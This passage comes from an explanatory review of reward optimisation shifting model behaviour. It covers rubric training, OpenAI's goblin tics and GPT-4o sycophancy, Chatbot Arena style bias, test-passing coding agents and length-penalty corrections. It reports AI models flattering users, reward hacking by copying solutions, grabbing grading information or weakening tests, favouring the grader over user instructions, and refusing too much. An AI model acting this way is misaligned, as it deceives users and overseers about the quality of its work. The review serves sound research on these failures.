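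For example, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for this case, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral to a doctor. Length alone doesn't explain the low scores. Halving the response limit made the trained policy's answers 42% shorter, but they still scored only 27.1 on the physicians' criteria. The paper attributes the fall in scores mainly to adding up separate criteria, because other ways of combining the same criteria recovered a third or more of the loss.

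DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, applied the physicians' criteria and agreed with individual physicians slightly less often than they agreed with each other (0.62 versus 0.65 on a balanced measure of accuracy). Comparisons without a rubric depended more on which model was the judge. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model in 66% of the pairs where it chose a winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%, so whether training appeared to help or harm the model there depended on the judge.

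### When does rubric training improve a model?

Rubric training can also produce better answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the policy trained on writing improved on two writing benchmarks, and both judges preferred its answers to the starting model's almost every time they chose a winner. The average over seven benchmarks in four domains rose from 39.2 to 45.6 for the smaller model and from 44.0 to 50.4 for the larger one. Not all of the gain came from better coverage or presentation, since scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, rose by 3.6 and 6.9 points. Scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by 2.6 and 0.2 points.

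Other researchers have found improvements on general instructions. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained three models on 2,000 user queries, using rubrics from several different generators. Rubrics from every generator improved all three models on BiGGen-Bench and AlpacaEval, neither of which was used in training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* compared fixed, human-written rubrics with rubrics that gained new criteria during training, based on differences between pairs of answers. Models trained with the changing rubrics scored up to 8 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval, GPQA and Arena-Hard, which suggests that the fixed rubrics had left out something useful. But when Ryu and colleagues applied this method to medicine, the trained model won only 10.6% of comparisons with the starting model under the stricter judging instructions.

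A benchmark can be independent of training and still have the same omissions as the training rubric. HealthBench is also a checklist, and 76% of its weight is on criteria that reward the presence of something. The HealthBench score of the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong verifier rose from 0.21 to 0.31. But on the same prompts, judges without the rubric rated the policy's answers 0.24 points worse overall, and they preferred the starting model in 57% of the cases where judging with and without the rubric each produced a winner. The corresponding figure was 82% on the RubricHub prompts, where the policy's answers had also grown more, to 2.8 times their original length compared with 1.7 times on HealthBench.

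## Where has the shift appeared in released models, leaderboards and coding agents?

Researchers trained the models in these experiments to study them, so they knew what the reward was. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their rewards, so outsiders can only count patterns in a model's output and guess at the cause. OpenAI has partly disclosed its rewards in two cases, one about goblins and one about flattery.

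### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its metaphors and asked colleagues to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

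The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced most of the mentions of "goblin" to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as the average response without that personality.

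This doesn't prove that training was responsible, since an instruction to be playful could produce odd metaphors in any model. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare the scores that the model's answers had received during reinforcement learning. Within each task, the comparison was between answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers that didn't. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring answers with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

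Comparing answers to the same task was the right test, since a policy controls its answers but not its prompts. But OpenAI doesn't report adding a goblin to an otherwise unchanged answer, so the answers with creatures may have received higher rewards because they were more playful in other ways. Whatever the reason for the higher rewards, training made answers with goblins more likely. The 76.2% is the share of datasets that showed an advantage, not the size of the advantage.

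OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts can change its answers to the rest.

OpenAI also describes a slower route, in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised training and a later model can learn the tic by imitation. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised training data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics too, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

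OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders lack the data to check it. It gives good evidence of an incentive and a shift in output, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers. OpenAI calls a single "little goblin" harmless or even charming, and a stray metaphor takes up only a few words, so the answers may have been no less accurate or useful than before. Goblins were also unusually easy to count. A habit such as hedging less often could presumably spread the same way, and a search for particular words would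 be much less likely to find it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes people give ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI combined this with other changes, such as fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

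A modest change in the weights of two rewards can reverse an incentive. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a frank one, and the reward from users' votes scores it 1.5 points higher. If the primary reward has 70% of the weight, flattery changes the total by −0.7 + 0.45 = −0.25 points, and training discourages it. If the weights are equal, flattery changes the total by −0.5 + 0.75 = +0.25 points, and training encourages it. (These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's posts don't give the real ones.)

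Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

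The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it was not a *held-out evaluation*, one that is independent of training. OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval, and its A/B tests measure that approval partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The expert testers' judgments were closer to a held-out evaluation, but OpenAI overruled them.

This case also depends on the company's own account, which is more tentative than the one about goblins. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish rates of sycophancy before and after the update, or results from a version trained without the new reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose comments appear in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, but his view of the method is not evidence about this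 model.

OpenAI judged that the update had lowered quality and withdrew it from a product with 500 million weekly users. Users in the A/B test apparently disagreed, at least at first. People may like flattery in the moment and be worse off for it later, and a vote on a single response can't measure the later harm.

### Style on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public ranking. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to optimise for the votes even if they never train on them directly. For example, a company that tries several versions of a model and releases the highest-ranked one does something similar to best-of-n.

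The ranking comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with one number for the strength of each model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, added terms for style:

> P(A beats B) = σ(strength(A) − strength(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values before rescaling it, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between short answers (0.33 for 40 and 20 tokens) than between long ones (0.02 for 520 and 500). Fitting the formula to the votes gives a coefficient γ for each feature and a new strength for each model. The new strength estimates how the model would do against an opponent that wrote in the same style.

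Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists tend to be longer.

Controlling for style changed several ranks substantially. This table gives them for all prompts and for a subset of hard prompts:

| Model | All prompts | All, style controlled | Hard prompts | Hard, style controlled |
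| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The two "mini" models fell the furthest. GPT-4o-mini's original rank had surprised observers because OpenAI had built it to be small, not to be its best model. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks. But Claude also refused slightly too many requests, which would lose votes regardless of formatting, and the four style terms don't account for refusals.

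The site later extended the method to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When the site also controlled for emojis and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

These are outside measurements of a large number of real votes, and they agree with the laboratory audits of reward models, which found similar biases. But they are observational, as both posts acknowledge. If a model explains its reasoning, its answer may become both longer and better. The formula then attributes part of the improvement to length and underrates the model. A fall in rank therefore shows that a model's success was correlated with its style, not that its answers were bad. The rankings also don't compare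 a model before and after training, so they can't establish that any developer shifted its output to win votes.

### The dispute over Llama 4

Meta came closer than most to saying it had done so. When it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the site, by then called LMArena, for what the announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, called "an experimental chat version". The experimental version ranked second. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), it dropped to fifth with style control, and the released version later ranked 32nd.

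LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. In them, Meta's experimental model consistently wrote longer, more formatted answers and often used emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and LMArena changed its policies.

In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta hadn't said that the results differed from the downloadable model's. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on benchmark test sets. Users had also reported uneven quality, which he attributed to online services that hadn't yet set the model up properly.

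Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". He explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Length and formatting account for little of the difference between the two versions. Controlling for them lowered the experimental model by three places, and the released model ranked another 27 places below that. Some of the rest may come from emojis and an enthusiastic tone, which the standard style control did not adjust for, and some from a real difference in how well the two versions hold a conversation. Ranks also exaggerate the gap, because many models had almost the same score.

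In the votes, which are an outside measurement, people preferred the customised version. According to LMArena, Meta customised it to win such votes, which fits Meta's own statement that the model was optimised for chat. None of these accounts compares the accuracy of the two versions, so it is unknown whether the customisation made answers worse.

### Code that passes the tests

Coding agents, which are models that edit software on their own, are scored on the tests their code passes. SWE-bench, for years the standard benchmark, gives an agent real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, then runs software tests on the edited code. Developers can use the same kind of test as a reward. Code can pass these tests and still have faults. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists needless complexity, duplicated logic, fragile assumptions, poor error handling and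 wasted computing resources.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the tests that the human developers had written in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions, four of which had passed every test, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. This table gives the percentage of submissions with each problem:

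| Problem | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 100 | 25 |
| Too few new tests | 91 | 100 |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89 | 75 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73 | 75 |
| Other problems with code quality | 64 | 50 |

The two columns are similar except in the first row, so passing the tests was a poor guide to the other qualities. The last column covers only four submissions, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole task.

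The agent couldn't see the tests, so it would have been very difficult for it to write code that only satisfied them, and METR confirmed that it hadn't. METR also excluded several runs in which the agent found the human developer's solution online. The remaining problems therefore come from neglecting qualities that the tests don't measure, not from tampering.

In the second, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

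After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some patches for poor style or ignoring the project's standards, and others for breaking unrelated code or failing to solve the problem, so the tests had missed functional errors as well as poor quality.

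Two other papers provide smaller pieces of evidence for the shift. *SWE-Gate* (2026) created separate tests for the extra demands that maintainers make during review, such as compatibility with existing code, and many patches that passed the ordinary tests failed these. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) compared selected agent patches with human ones and found agents making the tests pass by suppressing a problem broadly instead of fixing it precisely.

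OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests can also reject valid solutions, because developers write them to validate one particular change. Such rejections seem to have had little effect on METR's comparison. When maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues.

METR's outside measurement of the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments is fairly solid for these projects. It doesn't show that training on tests made code worse, because METR compared two ways of judging finished models, not the same model before and after training. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

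If developers were raising test scores by neglecting code quality, the gap between test scores and scores based on maintainers' decisions should widen as models improve. METR found only weak evidence that it does. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which could easily be chance. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't count. Anthropic may have rewarded code quality in some other way, or code quality may improve with general skill.

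### Satisfying the tests without solving the task

Some coding agents earn the score without doing the task. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, defines reward hacking to include three kinds of behaviour: raising the score without solving the problem, obtaining the reference solution or hidden tests through a channel that should have been closed, and subverting the measurement itself. Subverting the measurement is tampering, but code that satisfies the visible tests and nothing else is closer to effort substitution, because those tests really do pass.

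FrogNano's researchers also record separately whether an attempt could have worked. If an agent weakens one of the tests that determine its score, they count this as reward hacking. But their grading system discards the agent's changes to those tests before running them, so the attempt can't affect the reward.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between passing visible tests and producing working software. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering a single feature. The held-out tests combine the same features, as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the agents did worse on the held-out ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

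*SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking because an agent working honestly from the specification could pass both sets, but this assumes the agent is capable enough. Suppose an honest agent gets each interaction between two features right 97% of the time. It will then pass a test that involves two interactions 94% of the time, and one that involves ten 74% of the time. If tests of larger programs involve more interactions, the gap will widen with program size even if the agent never cheats. Smaller models had larger gaps, which is at least as consistent with lower ability as with a greater tendency to cheat.

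*Countdown-Code* (2026) explicitly makes the same objection, that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking. It therefore has a language model read each solution along with both sets of tests and decide whether the solution is a cheat. It then divides the number of cheats by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests, because dividing by all solutions would make a model that failed every visible test look perfectly honest.

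Held-out tests measure whether the software works, so the *SpecBench* gap is good evidence that visible tests overstate quality, though the cause of the gap is inferred.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects direct evidence of cheating from reviews of what agents did. The coding-software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark called SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of another benchmark. These attempts involved obtaining answers or grading information, which is more a problem of access and security than of how an agent divides its effort.

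Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found the same, with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception, and *SpecBench* found the opposite. This is probably partly because they define hacking differently. *SpecBench* counts a failed held-out test, while Cursor counts a copied solution, which would pass such a test.

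Few of these studies observe a model during training. In one that does, also covered in Rogero's survey, OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 on statements about what users and developers prefer and what the grading program rewards. They then tested which the model followed when the instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. This is a measured shift toward whatever earns the score, but the researchers set up the conflict themselves and didn't measure the quality of the model's ordinary code.

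## Does penalising one rewarded feature remove the incentive or move it?

Researchers have tried to remove unwanted features from rewards, mostly length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that penalising one rewarded surface feature can cause *bias substitution*, a shift to another rewarded surface feature.

In an earlier example, a reward model gave an answer 0.405 points for being longer and another 0.405 for using bold text. Subtracting 0.405 points from the longer answer removes only the reward for length, so the policy still has an incentive to add bold text. It is less clear whether the policy will add more bold text than it would have without the correction.

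### Five ways to take length out of a reward

The simplest correction is a direct penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every character or token. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character. They had two reward models pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the resulting pairs with DPO. In all four combinations of reward model and language model, the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and lowered the ordinary win rate. In the best case, the length-controlled rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, while the ordinary rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2% and the answers became 28% shorter. Some fall in the ordinary rate is expected, because the judge tends to favour longer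 answers.

A direct length penalty lowers the score as much for a useful sentence as for padding of the same length. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) instead train the reward model to distinguish the two, using pairs of answers that vary length and content separately. They rewrite answers to change the length but keep the meaning, for example by adding filler, and to change the meaning but keep the length, for example by replacing a detail. If the reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B, but the ranking usually reverses when only the lengths change, they add a pair in which A is as short as B and B is labelled better. They also train the reward model to score A above a worse answer of the same length.

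With this method, the length-controlled win rate of a policy based on OpenLLaMA-3B rose from 19.0% to 37.2% and its answers became shorter, although Lamparth and colleagues note that this result has no uncertainty estimate. The method could also reinforce other biases, because the reversed label follows the reward model's own choice between answers of equal length. If that choice was based on bold text, the new pair teaches a preference for bold text.

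Another approach fits a curve that predicts the reward from length alone, then corrects for it. *Post-hoc reward calibration* (2025) subtracts the curve from a finished reward model's scores. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds the curve into the reward model. A curve can fit better than a constant penalty because the reward for extra length levels off after roughly 100 tokens. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the method raised the length-controlled win rate and shortened answers in all seven settings tested, including best-of-n, DPO and GRPO. The reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences changed by less than one percentage point.

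A reward model can also have separate outputs, or *heads*, for length and quality. In ODIN (2024), training pushes the score from one head to correlate with length and the score from the other not to, and the developer then discards the length head. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object that some questions call for long answers. They keep the length head and add a third one, which reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

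> reward = quality score + (weight for this prompt) × (length score)

They compared this with ODIN and with length balancing, the method that Singhal and colleagues had used to remove the correlation between length and preference from the training data. GPT-4o judged the trained policies against one trained with an ordinary reward model:

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Errors where raters preferred the longer answer (%) | Tokens per answer after training | Wins / losses against the ordinary policy (%) |
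| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 19.5 | 261 | – |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1 | 44.3 | 125 | 25 / 45 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 45.1 | 206 | 28 / 31 |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 63.2 | 30.5 | 228 | 37 / 28 |

Length balancing made answers much shorter than the starting model's 198 tokens, and worse. The prompt-dependent weight produced the best of the four policies and shortened answers the least. This supports the objection, although it comes from a single training run.

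The last method changes the reward model's internal representation. Before a reward model gives a score, it turns the answer into a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues average these numbers over long correct answers and over concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents length. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

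> h′ = h − (p · h) p

Two answers whose representations differ only along p now get the same score. Across five reward models, this reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues attached labels of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked whether each reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it could answer correctly. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of the component along each direction left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation at 0.35, so the right strength depends on the reward model.

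### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They consider whether the correction changed true quality and whether it changed any unwanted feature other than its target. In plain words, their classes are:

| Change in true quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
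| --- | --- | --- |
| Better | Success | Success with a side shift |
| No change | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

The right-hand column includes both increases and decreases. If a length penalty also removes needless bold text and the answers are otherwise equally good, the result counts as neutral bias substitution, even though no unwanted feature has increased. The classes describe outcomes without identifying their cause.

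A simple mathematical model from the same paper shows one possible cause. It assumes that the features of the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution, and that the reward is a sum of features. If a correction removes one point of reward per unit of length, then under the formula for the optimal policy:

> change in another feature = −(covariance of that feature with length) / β

If the starting policy's longer answers have more bold text, the correction reduces bold text. If its longer answers sound less confident, the correction makes answers more confident. A feature unrelated to length doesn't change. The same formula holds for quality, so the correction lowers quality if the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better.

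Penalising length, for example, might increase agreement with users. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to people who had described their own bad behaviour on Reddit. Answers that endorsed the behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage endorsement even if the reward for endorsement itself stayed the same.

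None of this requires the policy to have a fixed amount of optimisation that moves elsewhere when one reward disappears. With a fixed β, the reward for bold text has the same effect whether or not length is also rewarded. A fixed limit on KL distance, however, can shift optimisation to the remaining features. If the limit is 1 nat and the reward favours two unrelated features equally, optimisation raises each by 1 standard deviation. If the developer then removes one of them from the reward, the policy can use the whole distance to raise the other by 1.41 standard deviations. Something similar could happen in standard GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so a correction that makes the rewards vary less gives the remaining features more weight.

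### An experiment with a length penalty

To see whether substitution occurs in training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the earlier audit, minus a length penalty:

> reward = reward model score − λ · (tokens/100)

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. Each run trained for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, with answers cut off at 256 tokens. They measured accuracy on 1,000 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, a set of open-ended general-knowledge questions. For each TriviaQA question, the model gave an answer and the probability that it was correct.

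| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average answer on UltraFeedback (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

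With λ = 8, the model became less accurate on TriviaQA, more confident, and worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the starting model, so the penalty caused these changes. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful bias substitution. How far accuracy fell is uncertain, since the 95% interval at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. They found no significant change in how often the model abandoned an answer when the user pushed back.

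Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15. Average confidence rose by only 0.04.

The λ = 8 penalty also did more than undo a length bias. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because of the 256-token limit, and this penalty shortened them by 34. The λ = 4 penalty returned answers to about their original length, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment therefore shows clear harm only from a penalty that made answers shorter than the starting model's.

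### Redirected optimisation or the effect of brevity?

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. The reward model leaves an incentive to sound confident, since the earlier audit found that Skywork-Llama-8B favoured correct answers much less often when they were hedged. A separate audit of this reward model, which they cite, found ten features that it rewarded and a stronger model disliked, including invented supporting details. Similarly, in image recognition, correcting a classifier's reliance on one misleading cue increased its reliance on another.

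But a shorter answer could be worse simply because it has less room for reasoning, recalling relevant facts or expressing doubt. This would explain why accuracy didn't change on MMLU, which requires only a single letter. It would also explain why TriviaQA accuracy fell. A reward for confidence doesn't predict that fall, because a policy could earn the reward by sounding more certain about the same answers.

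The brevity explanation also has a problem. Lamparth and colleagues measured the fall in length on UltraFeedback but don't report the length of the TriviaQA answers. If the starting model already replied with just an answer and a probability, the penalty had little to remove, and leaving out hedges wouldn't directly raise the stated probability, since 0.9 is no shorter than 0.6. In that case, both explanations require that habits the model learned on UltraFeedback carried over to TriviaQA. The model may also have declined to answer more often, which would lower its accuracy, but the researchers didn't measure refusals.

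A training run that rewards only length could distinguish between the two explanations. It could use Singhal and colleagues' length formula with a target of 170 tokens. The formula doesn't reward confidence, so optimisation would have no other rewarded feature to move to. If accuracy still fell and confidence still rose by as much, brevity would be enough to explain the result. Otherwise, the reward model's other preferences must have contributed.

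A second run could keep the length penalty but remove the reward model's preference for confidence, using the method of Fein and colleagues. Confidence would then stop rising if redirected optimisation was the cause, but would still rise if brevity was. Another test, which needs no further training, would be to prompt the λ = 8 model to reason at length before answering TriviaQA questions. If its accuracy recovered, training would have removed only its tendency to write enough, not its knowledge.

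Lamparth and colleagues instead suggest measuring whether the reward model scores confident answers higher when length is the same. This would confirm the incentive, but the incentive was also present at λ = 0, where confidence didn't rise. Distinguishing redirected optimisation from excessive brevity matters because a developer could address the first by also correcting the reward for confidence, while the remedy for the second is a smaller penalty.

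Evidence from other models is limited. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study that tested a similar penalty on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence. The study gave examples of excessive refusal but didn't compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy. Refusals are usually short, so a length penalty could encourage them directly.

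### Re-testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested post-hoc reward calibration and the linear-direction method. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models chose the best, with and without a correction. On AlpacaEval, calibration appeared to work almost perfectly. The average size of the correlation between length and reward, pooled across all prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

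But best-of-n depends on the correlation within prompts, not on this *pooled* one. The next table gives the average correlation within prompts, and how often the answers chosen with each correction beat those chosen without it, after controlling for length:

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removing a direction | Win rate, calibration (%) | Win rate, direction removed (%) |
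| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

After calibration, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt. One of them, AllenAI-Llama-8B, had already done so. The average size of the correlation between length and reward within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

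A pooled correction can overshoot when some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores. If reward rises by 1 point per 100 words across all prompts, but by only 0.2 points among answers to the same prompt, subtracting 1 point per 100 words leaves a penalty of 0.8 points per 100 words within each prompt. The correction can also be too small. On GSM8K's school maths problems, calibration left all five reward models favouring longer answers, perhaps because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores. Average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, and for AllenAI-Llama-8B it fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

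These results show that a correction can look successful on a pooled measure but fail where the reward model is used to choose between answers. They don't show bias substitution, because Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure other features of the chosen answers. The losses on AlpacaEval may equally be due to overcorrection.

The correlation within prompts also doesn't reliably predict quality. Calibration gave Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the strongest preference for short answers, yet its win rate was above 50%. Removing a direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B brought its correlation close to zero but produced the lowest win rate in the table.

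The linear-direction method did better overall, improving the AlpacaEval results for four of the five reward models. It also raised average GSM8K accuracy to 62.8%, but this gain came entirely from DeBERTa, the oldest of the five. Fein and Lamparth developed the method themselves, so the comparison isn't fully independent. They also ran calibration at a single strength, without tuning it for each reward model.

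Shinoda and colleagues also used the same calibration method to label training data for DPO. The length-controlled win rate rose in all four combinations of reward model and policy, in one case from 55.3% to 60.6%, while the ordinary win rate fell in three. They also found that the bias clearly reversed on RM-Bench, a test in which the correct answer is sometimes more elaborate in style and sometimes plainer. Calibration lowered the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX from 88.4% to 59.6% when the correct answer was the more elaborate one, and raised it from 49.8% to 80.1% when it was the plainer one. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the reversal did not show in the average.

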